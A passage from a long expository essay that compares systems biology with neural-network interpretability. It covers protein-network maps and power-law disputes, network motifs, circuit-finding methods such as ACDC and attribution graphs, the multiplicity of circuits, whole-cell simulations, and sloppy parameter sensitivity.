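Even a steady score would not prove that compensation is useful to the neural network. Alon's group allowed that exact adaptation in bacteria might likewise be a side effect of some other important property, though they had some evidence against this. Mutants that adapt only partially are poor at finding attractants even if they tumble at nearly the normal rate, while mutants that adapt exactly but tumble at an unusual rate do about as well as normal cells. An interpretability researcher could look for ordinary texts on which a head contributes little and check whether its supposed backups become active there. If disabling the backups makes predictions worse on those texts but not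 on others, the backups do something that training would reward.

Another test would be to train two neural networks from the same starting weights, randomly switching off heads during the training of one, and compare how well each compensates for an ablation. Researchers can also follow the history that Frank could not find in biology, because the developers of the Pythia models published many intermediate versions saved during training. If Frank's argument applies to neural networks, some early components should become less accurate after later ones begin to correct them.

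## Maps of connections and their recurring patterns

Biologists knew how the parts of *E. coli*'s chemotaxis system were connected, but many still credited the wrong feedback loop with its exact adaptation. They had no wiring diagram at all for most of what a cell does. Around 2000, new methods let them test thousands of proteins for contact with one another, and they began to map whole cells. Many hoped the shape of the map would explain how a cell behaves, even where nobody had measured its reaction rates.

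### How biologists draw the maps

A protein-interaction map has a dot for each protein and a line between any two that bind. Most of the lines come from two methods. In a yeast two-hybrid screen, biologists attach half of a genetic switch to one protein, the bait, and the other half to a second protein, the prey. If the two bind inside a yeast cell, the halves join and turn on a gene whose activity is easy to see. In affinity purification, biologists break cells open, pull out the bait with any prey stuck to it, and identify the prey with a mass spectrometer.

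A gene-regulation map has arrows instead, each leading from a regulatory protein to a gene it turns up or down. For *E. coli*, databases collect these arrows from decades of separate experiments. For human cells, researchers often infer them from mRNA measurements by looking for genes whose activity rises and falls together. This is less reliable, because two genes may vary together when neither regulates the other, for example if a third gene regulates both.

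Protein-interaction maps also contain many errors, because some proteins stick together in the test but never meet in a living cell. *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias* (Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues, 2024) cites estimated false-positive rates of 10–40% for the two main methods, and one estimate as high as 80%.

The maps are also uneven, and a protein can end up at the centre of one because many people have worked on it. Blumenthal and colleagues pooled 41,862 studies of human proteins, which reported 471,693 interactions among 17,865 proteins. Proteins that biologists had used more often as bait tended to have more reported partners (a correlation of 0.57). Biologists choose baits that interest them, most of all proteins involved in disease. Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro (*Correcting for the study bias associated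 with protein–protein interaction measurements reveals differences*, 2015) point out that proteins which drive tumours seem to have unusually many partners, but that biologists have also looked for their partners more often.

### Hubs and power laws

The best-known claim about the maps came from Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001), in *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*. Their map of yeast had 1,870 proteins and 2,240 interactions, an average of 2.4 partners per protein. If proteins acquired partners at random, nearly all would have a number close to the average. Instead, most had very few and a handful, the hubs, had more than 15. Jeong and colleagues described this with a power law, in which the fraction of proteins with *k* partners is

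*p*(*k*) = *Ck*^(−α),

where *C* and α are constants. If α is 2.5, proteins with twice as many partners are about 5.7 times rarer, whether one goes from 2 partners to 4 or from 20 to 40. Since the same rule holds at every size, such a map is called scale-free. (The yeast map followed the rule only up to about 20 partners, above which there were too few proteins.)

A scale-free map should tolerate random damage, because most of its dots are not hubs. In a computer simulation, Jeong and colleagues deleted proteins from the map at random, and its overall shape hardly changed. When they deleted the hubs, the paths between the remaining proteins quickly grew longer. In real yeast, about 21% of proteins with five or fewer partners were essential, compared with about 62% of those with more than 15. This seemed to explain why yeast survives most single knockouts. But only about a dozen proteins (0.7%)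 had more than 15 partners, so the 62% figure comes from seven or eight lethal deletions.

Four years later, Tanaka, Yi and Doyle (2005) reanalysed two protein-interaction maps that biologists had called scale-free, and found that neither followed a power law. The largest test came from Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, who collected 927 data sets on networks of every kind, about half of them biological. For each, they fitted a power law to the better-connected part of the data and checked whether the data could plausibly have come from it. They then fitted other distributions to the same data and calculated

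*R* = *L*(power law) − *L*(alternative),

where *L* is the logarithm of the probability of the data under each fit. A clearly positive *R* favours the power law. A power law modified to have fewer of the largest hubs beat the plain one in 51% of the data sets. Among the other rivals, the most successful was the log-normal distribution, which also produces a few dots with very many connections. It beat the power law in 45% of the data sets and lost in 12%, with no clear winner in the rest. Only 4% of the data sets met the strictest definition of scale-free, and 43% met none of the five definitions. Among the biological ones, these figures were 6% and 61%, although networks of growing fungi and slime moulds make up a large share of the 61%. Broido and Clauset reached the same conclusion in the journal version of 2019.

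Some physicists disagreed. Real networks are finite, so even a truly scale-free one must run out of large hubs, and a strict test may reject it for that reason. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) reports a different test, which shrinks each network by sampling its dots at random and checks whether the distributions at different sizes follow one common rule. Many networks passed. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that more careful terminology would settle much of the dispute. That seems right for the narrow question of whether to call these networks scale-free, because both sides agree that a few dots have far more connections than the rest.

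A biologist could conclude little from a power law in a network's connections. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* shows that networks whose nodes have exactly the same numbers of connections can still be wired very differently. Broido and Clauset add that several processes produce power laws, so finding one does not show how a network formed.

In the case of proteins, one of those processes may be the work of the biologists. Suppose that no two proteins bind at all, and that each test of a pair has a small probability *f* of a false positive. Each time biologists use a protein *u* as bait, they test it against *n* others and record about *nf* false partners. If they use it *b*(*u*) times, its number of recorded partners will be roughly

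*k*(*u*) ≈ *b*(*u*)*nf* + constant,

where the constant counts the times that other baits falsely picked up *u*, and is about the same for every protein. Blumenthal and colleagues simulated this with 16,777 proteins and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,700, so each use as bait adds about ten false partners. They took the numbers *b*(*u*) from a real database, where they follow a power law because a few proteins are extremely popular. The simulated map contained about as many interactions as the real one and also followed a power law, although every line in it was false.

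The simulation does not show that the real map is false, and it assumes that biologists test each bait against every other protein, which they usually don't. Blumenthal and colleagues also simulated more realistic cases and found that once the error rate passes roughly 0.6–2.5%, a map is almost useless for judging whether the true interactions follow a power law. They consider this threshold very low compared with the estimates of 10–40%. But those estimates are probably the share of *reported* interactions that are wrong, while the simulated error rate is the share of non-binding pairs that test positive. At 10% per pair, each bait would have about 1,700 false partners, far more than real baits have. The comparison is therefore weaker than it looks, though a rate of 1 in 1,700 was enough in the simpler simulation.

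Their other evidence comes from real data. Among single studies that reported at least 200 interactions, those without a power law outnumbered those with one by about 3.5 to 1. But when Blumenthal and colleagues merged 300 studies that had no power law, the result had one in 83% of trials. Correcting for the bias also changed which proteins were hubs. In the pooled map, the top 50 were associated with cancer and many other diseases. When the researchers counted only a protein's appearances as prey, the top 50 included many chaperones, which help other proteins fold and so really do need many partners. (The hubs that Kendiukhov found in Geneformer don't have this problem, because the study ablated every reasonably active feature in the layer.)

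By then, biologists were relying on the power law to analyze data. WGCNA, a program that groups genes with similar activity, adjusts its settings so that the resulting map fits a power law as well as possible. More than 17,000 papers cite WGCNA.

The link between hubs and lethality has held up better than the power law. Jeong and colleagues took most of their data from systematic screens, which are less skewed by researchers' preference for certain proteins. The review *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* found the same link in most of the studies it covers, but warned that nobody had properly investigated how much errors in the maps affect it. In 2008 Elena Zotenko and colleagues argued that yeast hubs tend to be essential because many of them belong to large groups of proteins that do an essential job together, rather than because of their position in the map. Members of such a group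 have many partners because they bind to each other, and removing one is lethal because the cell needs the group.

### Small patterns that recur

In 2002 Ron Milo, Uri Alon and colleagues counted every pattern of three or four connected dots in several networks, including the gene-regulation map of *E. coli*. They used the term "network motifs" for the patterns that occurred more often than expected by chance.

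The difficulty is to say what chance would predict. A map with a few very active regulators will contain many triangles whatever its purpose, so comparing it with a completely random map would prove little. Milo and colleagues instead shuffled the real map. They picked two arrows, A→B and C→D, exchanged their targets to give A→D and C→B, and repeated this many times. Every gene keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows, but the larger pattern disappears. They counted each pattern in many shuffled maps and calculated

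*Z* = (count in the real map − average count in the shuffled maps) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

In a feed-forward loop, a regulator X acts on a gene Z both directly and through a second regulator, Y. This pattern occurred 40 times in *E. coli*, compared with an average of about 7 in the shuffled maps.

Alon's group then worked out what such a loop could do. Suppose a signal switches on X, Y then takes ten minutes to build up, and Z needs both X and Y. If the signal lasts five minutes, X switches off before Y has built up, and Z never switches on. If it lasts thirty minutes, Z switches on after ten minutes and off again as soon as the signal ends. The loop therefore doesn't respond to brief signals, which could keep a cell from making proteins in response to a random fluctuation. Experiments on the genes with which *E. coli* digests the sugar arabinose confirmed this delay.

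But the loop's behaviour depends on how Z combines its inputs, which the arrows on the map don't show. The philosophical review *Network Analyses in Systems Biology* explains that if either X or Y is enough to activate Z, Z instead responds to a brief signal at once and stays active through brief interruptions.

Other researchers found that this is a general problem. In 2006 Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark studied another common motif, the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two genes. When they varied the parameters in their equations for the motif, its responses ranged so widely that it had no characteristic behaviour. In 2015 Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner examined nearly 17 million simulated circuits of three genes. Circuits with the same arrows could produce anywhere from twelve to almost thirty thousand different patterns of gene activity, depending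 on how the genes combined their inputs. Most patterns could also come from more than one arrangement of arrows, so in these simulations one generally could not infer a circuit's function from its wiring, or its wiring from its function.

In 2004 Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also criticised the statistics. They pointed out that nerve cells are more likely to connect with their neighbours, and that this alone produces some of the motifs Milo's group had found in a worm's nervous system. A pattern can therefore be more common in the real map than in a shuffled one without having been useful to the animal. *Network Analyses in Systems Biology* defends the search as a way to find patterns worth testing, even if the comparison is flawed. This defence is reasonable, and the feed-forward loop is a good example of such a pattern, but it means that motifs only suggest hypotheses about function,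 which experiments such as the one on arabinose have to test.

Cells may also depend less on their exact regulatory connections than researchers assume when they search for motifs. In 2008 Mark Isalan and colleagues made nearly 600 strains of *E. coli*, each with one new regulatory connection, and the bacteria tolerated about 95% of the additions.

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) applied shuffling to neural networks in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They trained small image classifiers, shuffled the connections in several ways, and measured the classifiers' accuracy instead of counting patterns. Accuracy stayed high only when each connection kept its sign, positive or negative, and the overall distribution of positive and negative connections stayed the same. Under those conditions, it hardly fell on the easy task of telling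 a handwritten 0 from a 7. However, every unit in these classifiers connects to every unit in the next layer, so a shuffle that preserves all the signs rearranges only the strengths. The experiment shows that the strengths matter less than the signs on easy tasks, but it hardly tests whether the wiring matters.

### Connections missing from the diagram

Even a map without errors might leave out something important. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (Mellis and Raj, 2015) illustrates this with an experiment by Adrian Thompson that resembles Bird and Layzell's evolved radio. Thompson used about 4,100 generations of simulated evolution to configure 100 cells on a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. He then froze every cell whose output made no difference. Five of the remaining cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet freezing them made it work worse,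 in one case much worse. They presumably acted through a physical effect missing from the wiring diagram. Normalisation in a transformer is a milder case, since removing one head rescales the contributions of all the others without any direct connection between them.

Mellis and Raj use this to question whether a cell consists of separable circuits at all. One example from their own field is the gene *elt-2*, which biologists called the master regulator of the gut in the worm *C. elegans* because switching it on is enough to make cells turn into gut. But worms without *elt-2* still grow a rough gut. Worms that also lack *elt-7* are much worse off, but even they have some normal gut cells scattered among the defective ones. Mellis and Raj also discuss CellNet, a program that infers gene-regulation maps from mRNA. When researchers turned skin-like cells into neurons by switching on three regulators,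 CellNet analysis showed that the new neurons still had traces of their old pattern of gene activity, so the three "master" genes controlled much of the change but not all of it.

Mellis and Raj admit that other biologists read the same evidence differently, and think that most of the thousands of genes that respond to a typical disturbance may be irrelevant to it, while a few core circuits may account for the important effects. They also say that many of their own arguments are probably wrong in some way. Their best evidence against clean circuits is the repeated failure to find them in animals, and their chip shows only that evolution need not produce any. In another test, CellNet suggested changes that would help turn one kind of immune cell into another, and the changes worked, so an inferred map can evidently help to control a cell even when nobody can separate its circuits.

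### Finding circuits in a neural network

Interpretability researchers start with a map that has no errors and no bias toward particular components, because the program that runs the neural network specifies every connection. But the map is nearly useless by itself. Each attention head or block of neurons in a transformer can use the output of any earlier one, so almost every component connects to all later ones. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, this gives 80,581 connections. Researchers want to know which of these connections matter for a particular task.

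The standard experiment, activation patching, takes three runs. Researchers first run the neural network on a normal text, then on a corrupted version without the information the task requires, saving its activations each time. In the third run, they use the normal text again but replace one activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the answer gets worse, that activation carried information the task requires.

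ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, does this by sending the corrupted signal through each of them. Let *p* be the full network's probabilities for the next token, and *q* its probabilities when the connection in question, together with all those already removed, carries corrupted signals. ACDC removes the connection if

KL(*p*, *q*) < τ,

where KL is a measure of how far *q* is from *p*, and is zero if they are identical. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit that imitates the full network less well. How well a circuit imitates the full network is called its faithfulness. Other methods estimate the effects of all the connections at once from gradients, which is much faster.

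Backup routes also make the circuit ACDC finds depend on the order in which it tests them. If either of two routes is good enough alone, ACDC can remove the one it tests first but then has to keep the other.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published maps with finer parts, called attribution graphs, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They replace its blocks of neurons with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce what the neurons compute using a small number of active features. They then run a single prompt, hold each head's attention pattern fixed, and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. The effect of one feature on another is then a sum of products, so they can calculate it exactly, draw it as an arrow and discard the weak arrows.

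For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that make the model answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is better evidence than the graph alone, because the transcoder might use a route that the model itself does not.

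Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure reflects their own judgment, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the graphs explain. Even when a graph gives insight, it captures only part of the computation, and some of the rest is in the correction terms. The method also holds attention fixed, so it cannot explain why a head attends to one word rather than another, though Anthropic researchers extended it to attention later in 2025. Each graph describes a single prompt, so finding a general rule requires comparing many graphs.

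### One task, many circuits

Reports on circuits often refer to "the" circuit for a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether a task has only one circuit, using neural networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Then they tested every subset of its neurons and connections to see which could do the task alone.

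They found 85 circuits that never made a mistake. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activity. That makes 45,543 explanations of how a handful of neurons computes one of the simplest functions in logic. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for each inside the network. They found both, in 159 places altogether, and both passed the usual test, which requires that changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons.

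As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations that began with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had just one such explanation. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger image classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has to get only four cases right to pass. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its parts for many more tasks, which might narrow the choice of explanations further, but it also has many more parts to choose from.

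Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that a neural network can have more than one explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but give the same predictions. Similarly, if an explanation lets us predict or control a network, perhaps it need not be the only one. The comparison with physics is imperfect, though, because two circuits that use different neurons can lead to different predictions about what will happen if we remove a particular neuron from the full network. We can sometimes choose between such circuits with further experiments.

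It was also unclear whether the problem occurs in real language models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. The researchers made four sets of texts, each with words from a different frequency band, and a control set in which words appeared in proportion to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each model and set, with fresh texts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

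The models seemed at first to use different circuits for rare and common words, and a researcher who stopped there could easily have reported a special mechanism for rare words. Circuits for words in the same frequency band shared more connections than circuits from different bands. Rare words usually had larger circuits. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones.

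Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections that ACDC had found for only one band to those common to all five sets, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. If the connections were specialised, they should help mainly on their own band.

| Model size (weights) | Overlap of circuits, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
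|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12 | 10 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30 | 28 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45 | 43 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51 | 49 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 76 | 73 |

(Overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit.) The connections helped almost as much on the other bands. They also rarely appeared twice. Only 1–2% appeared in all three runs for their band, and alone they could not do the task at all. By contrast, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million weights.

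The researchers also took the activations at the end of a text in one band, inserted them into a run on a text from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first text's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and just as often when the texts came from different bands as when they came from the same one. The researchers call the misleading difference between the circuits "phantom specialization". The only real effect of frequency they found was that the models reach the answer in later layers when the words are rare.

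Much of the variation came from ACDC itself. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three runs on the same band, yet the circuit from each run worked about as well on the other runs' texts as on its own.

A common way of testing circuits, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, hides this. It keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the method selected. In the largest model, the connections common to all five sets scored about 12% under edge-level evaluation and about 97% under source-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation credits the circuit with the effects of connections outside it, so a high score is weak evidence that researchers have found the right connections.

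The main result is a failure to find a difference, so the researchers needed to show that their method could detect one. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the transformer had to copy from the text, and after another it had to ignore the text and answer from a table it had memorised. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on blocks of neurons. ACDC's circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this different, but it might still miss subtler differences in an ordinary language model.

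A small home-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the way they corrupt the signals, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the circuits of the three largest models hardly worked, so there was little to compare. With average activations, the home advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, but varied too much to be statistically significant. Slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

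A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave a similar result: connections from one band helped at least 94% as much on the others. Rare words did not have larger circuits this time, so that tendency was probably specific to the copying task. Both tasks are simple, and the largest model is tiny by current standards. ACDC also makes one decision for a connection at all positions in the text, so it would not detect if a model used the same connection at different positions for rare and common words. Three runs per band are few, but the 75 circuits already took about 736 hours of GPU time.

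The paper compares its result to degeneracy in biology but says it has not shown degeneracy in the model. ACDC could return different circuits because the model has several independent ways to copy, or because it has one way whose details are partly interchangeable. One of the paper's checks favours the second explanation. Removing a circuit's connections and leaving everything else in place reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to below 0.5% for the other six. If the model had a complete spare route, it should have kept some of its ability to copy.

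Researchers who want to publish a circuit should run the search several times and keep the connections that appear in most runs. They don't yet know whether circuits made of features are more stable. To test this for attribution graphs, they could train several transcoders on the same language model and check whether the same features and arrows appear each time.

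## Detailed simulation and the parameters that do not matter

The same arrows in a pathway map can produce very different behaviour, depending on numbers the map leaves out. Some biologists therefore tried to supply those numbers for every part of a cell and simulate the whole cell on a computer.

### A bacterium in 28 pieces

In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) simulated the life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite of the human urogenital tract with only 525 genes. They divided the cell's work into 28 processes, such as copying DNA, and wrote a separate submodel for each. The submodels use different mathematics because biologists knew much more about some processes than others. The metabolism submodel uses flux balance analysis, which needs few rate constants, while the RNA breakdown submodel removes molecules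 at random at a given average rate.

The simulation advances one second at a time. At each step the program divides the available molecules among the submodels, runs each submodel separately, and updates 16 groups of variables, such as the number of copies of each protein. Running them separately assumes that the processes hardly affect one another within a second. The simulation stops when the cell divides. According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* (2021), a run took about ten hours of computing, roughly as long as a real cell takes to divide.

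Karr and colleagues collected more than 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (2023) reports that the program is nearly 3,000 pages long. Some of the published numbers contradicted each other. For example, the measured amount of DNA in a cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of its chromosome. Much of the data came from other species, because *M. genitalium* is hard to study. It resists most antibiotics, nobody has a chemically defined medium for it, and it is so small that biologists need advanced microscopes to see it.

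Among 128 simulated cells, the time before DNA copying began varied by 64% and the copying time by 38%, but the whole cycle varied by only 9%. Karr and colleagues traced this to the building blocks of DNA. A cell that starts copying late has had longer to stockpile them, so it copies quickly until the stock runs out, and then only as fast as it can make more. The faster copying partly makes up for the late start, without any gene to regulate the timing. This is a hypothesis about real cells that the simulation could not confirm.

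Karr and colleagues also knocked out each gene in the simulation. They classed 284 genes as essential and 117 as dispensable, which agreed with earlier experiments in 79% of cases. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the organism's genes are essential. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* counts 382 of the 525, so calling every gene essential would be right 73% of the time, though the share may differ among the 401 genes that the simulation classified. Still, the agreement was much better than chance, and the researchers could see why a simulated cell died. Without certain metabolic genes, it couldn't make any of its main components. Without some genes needed for making protein, it grew almost normally at first, in some cases for more than a generation, and then slowed as its old proteins disappeared.

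The simulated processes used only about half of the energy that growing cells produce, leaving the rest unaccounted for. (The paper gives 44% as the missing share in one place and as the share accounted for in another.) The simulation also gave the wrong growth rate for four of the twelve knockout strains that Karr and colleagues grew in the laboratory.

Karr and colleagues learned more from these errors than from many of the successes. Simulated cells without the gene *lpdA* died, but real ones survived and grew about 40% more slowly than normal. Another enzyme was presumably doing the missing one's job badly. The researchers searched the genome for a similar protein and found Nox, whose gene lies beside two others involved in the same reaction. They calculated that Nox would need only about 5% of its capacity to explain the observed growth. For two other strains, they adjusted the speed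 of a substitute enzyme until the simulated growth rate matched the real one, and the new speeds were close to those measured in related bacteria. These results gave experimenters specific enzymes to test, but do not prove that the substitutes work as proposed.

### A cell with fewer unknown parts

A simulation can include a gene's function only if somebody knows it. In 2016, the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium, JCVI-syn3.0, with almost no genes beyond those it needs to grow in the laboratory, but biologists did not know exactly what 149 of its 473 genes did. They knew the general function of 84 of these, such as the class of reaction an enzyme catalyses, and knew nothing about what the other 65 did.

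Simulations mostly use a later version, JCVI-syn3A, which has 493 genes and divides more regularly. JCVI has counted 92 genes of unknown function in it. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) examines 56 proteins in the older version that still had no useful description. It compares their sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins, and proposes functions for about a quarter of them. One may be the missing transporter for a sugar that the cell has the enzymes to digest. About forty proteins still have no proposed function, although the cell dies or grows poorly if it loses almost any one of them.

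In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) simulated JCVI-syn3A with more than 7,200 reactions. They simulated the molecules' positions for only the first 20 minutes, because each run took eight to ten hours on a graphics processor. For the full cell cycle, they treated the cell as a well-stirred liquid. Of 207 simulated cells, 33 ran out of a substance they needed to import glucose, and their sugar metabolism stopped. Most rate constants came from related organisms, and the starting concentrations were largely scaled from *E. coli*. Where a necessary reaction had no known enzyme, the researchers assumed that an uncharacterised protein carried it out.

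Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the whole cell cycle in three dimensions, including how the cell changes shape as it divides. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, and the length of the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. The simulation also reproduced the typical lifetimes of mRNA molecules and the number of ribosomes.

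However, the two copies of the simulated chromosome did not separate by themselves, so the researchers pulled them apart with a force of about 12 piconewtons that has no counterpart in the cell. The simulation got the timing of division right even though an earlier step was fictitious.

Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, then tried to do without this force. SMC complexes are proteins that attach to DNA and reel it into loops. Let *N* be the number of complexes on a chromosome, *v* the speed at which each one moves, τ the time it stays attached, and *L* the length of the chromosome. The fraction of the chromosome in loops is then roughly

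loop coverage = *Nv*τ/*L*.

For example, a complex that moves at 500 base pairs a second for 50 seconds makes a loop of 25,000 base pairs. Twenty such loops total 500,000 base pairs, which is a coverage of 0.92 of the cell's chromosome. Maytin and colleagues simulated 27 combinations of *N*, *v* and τ, and the copies generally separated when the coverage was above 1. The two exceptions were a combination in which they separated at 0.92 and one in which they failed to separate at 1.29.

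The simulation still needed an artificial fix because looping made the chromosome collapse into a dense ball. The researchers repeatedly tripled the thickness of the DNA for a short time to spread it out again. They think this may make up for something missing from the simulation, perhaps the electric repulsion between strands. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) makes a similar criticism of other recent simulations of the chromosome. These simulations leave out most of the cell's proteins and all electric charge. They also place the ribosomes first and fit the DNA into the remaining space, which is the only reason the DNA fills the cell as it does in microscope images.

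More detail can expose such shortcuts, but it takes a lot of computation. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a model of JCVI-syn3A that represents 7,193 proteins as individual, simplified molecules. The modeled cell is half the normal diameter to keep the computation manageable.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

Chromosome separation depends mainly on the product *Nv*τ, so doubling the number of SMC complexes and halving the time each stays attached should change it little. An experimenter who watched only the chromosomes could estimate the product fairly well and still know little about *N*, *v* or τ individually.

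A simpler example shows how this works. Suppose that two substances decay at rates *a* and *b*, and that an instrument can measure only their sum,

*y* = exp(−*at*) + exp(−*bt*).

If *a* = *b* = 1, then *y* = 0.736 at time *t* = 1. Raising both rates to 1.1 lowers *y* to 0.666, a fall of about 10%. Moving them apart, to 0.9 and 1.1, raises *y* to 0.739, a change of only 0.5%. Each rate changes by 0.1 in both cases, but in the second the slower decay of one substance nearly offsets the faster decay of the other. The measurement therefore constrains the sum *a* + *b* much more tightly than the difference.

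Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, tested how common this is. They took 17 published models of processes such as cell division, daily rhythms and signalling, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters each. For each one they defined a cost that measures how much the behaviour changes when the parameters θ move away from their published values θ\*. Apart from a constant factor, the cost is

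χ²(θ) = average of (1/*T*) ∫ [(*y*(θ, *t*) − *y*(θ\*, *t*))/σ]² d*t*,

where *y* is the amount of one kind of molecule over time, σ is its largest value, and *T* is the length of the experiment. The average runs over all the molecules and experimental conditions in the model. The cost is zero at θ\* and rises as the behaviour changes.

How steeply it rises depends on the direction in which the parameters move. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated the Hessian, the table of second derivatives

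*H*ᵢⱼ = ∂²χ²/∂(log θᵢ)∂(log θⱼ)

at θ\*. They used logarithms in order to compare relative changes, since the parameters have different units. The Hessian has one eigenvector for each parameter, which is a direction that usually mixes many parameters, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue λ. A small move of length *u* along an eigenvector costs about ½λ*u*². Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff and those with small ones sloppy.

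For the two decaying substances, with the squared error at *t* = 1 as the cost, the eigenvalue is 4/*e*² ≈ 0.54 for moving both rates together and zero for moving them apart. (The change of 0.5% comes from higher-order terms, which the Hessian ignores.)

All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. For a given change in behaviour, the distance the parameters can move is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so they could typically move more than 1,000 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. The eigenvalues were also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there was no natural place to divide the important directions from the unimportant ones.

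One can't simply delete the unimportant parameters, because a single rate constant usually contributes to both stiff and sloppy directions. Changing it alone may therefore have a large effect, even though changing it together with others has almost none.

One of the 17 describes how growth factors activate ERK and related proteins in rat cells. Kevin Brown and colleagues had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter remained uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model could still predict ERK's activity after a dose of EGF when a drug blocks another branch of the pathway. Gutenkunst and colleagues compared this with what researchers could predict if they measured the parameters one by one:

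| What researchers know | Uncertainty of the parameters | Prediction of ERK activity |
|---|---|---|
| 14 experiments, fitted together | Each more than a factor of 50 | Very precise |
| Direct measurements of all 24 parameters that affect the prediction | Each about 25% either way | Precise |
| Direct measurements of 23, and an estimate of the last | About 25% either way for 23, a range of 1,000 for the last | Probably useless |

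Every parameter is known more precisely in the last row than in the first. But the errors in the first row lie along sloppy directions, because the fit has already excluded any combination that changes the measured behaviour. An error in a separately measured parameter generally has a stiff component. Leaving any one of about 18 of the 24 parameters unmeasured would have spoiled the prediction.

Gutenkunst and colleagues advise biologists to judge a model by its predictions, with realistic error margins, rather than by its parameters. Modellers still rely on this advice. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism in a respiring yeast* (2025) cites it to defend a model with many uncertain rate constants. But the advice covers only uncertainty about parameters, and assumes that the equations are roughly right. A model with the wrong equations can also fit the data, for instance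 if one simulated pathway stands in for two real ones.

### Is the cell sloppy, or only the model?

Estimating parameters is an inverse problem, because it works backwards from results to causes. *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* (Villaverde and Banga, 2014) cites Jacques Hadamard's conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and a small error in the data causes only a small error in the solution. Estimating the rates of the two decaying substances fails the second condition. Swapping *a* and *b* leaves *y* the same at all times, so no measurement of *y* can show which substance has which rate. Biologists call such parameters structurally unidentifiable. The difference between the rates is only practically unidentifiable, meaning that perfect data would reveal it but ordinary data may not.

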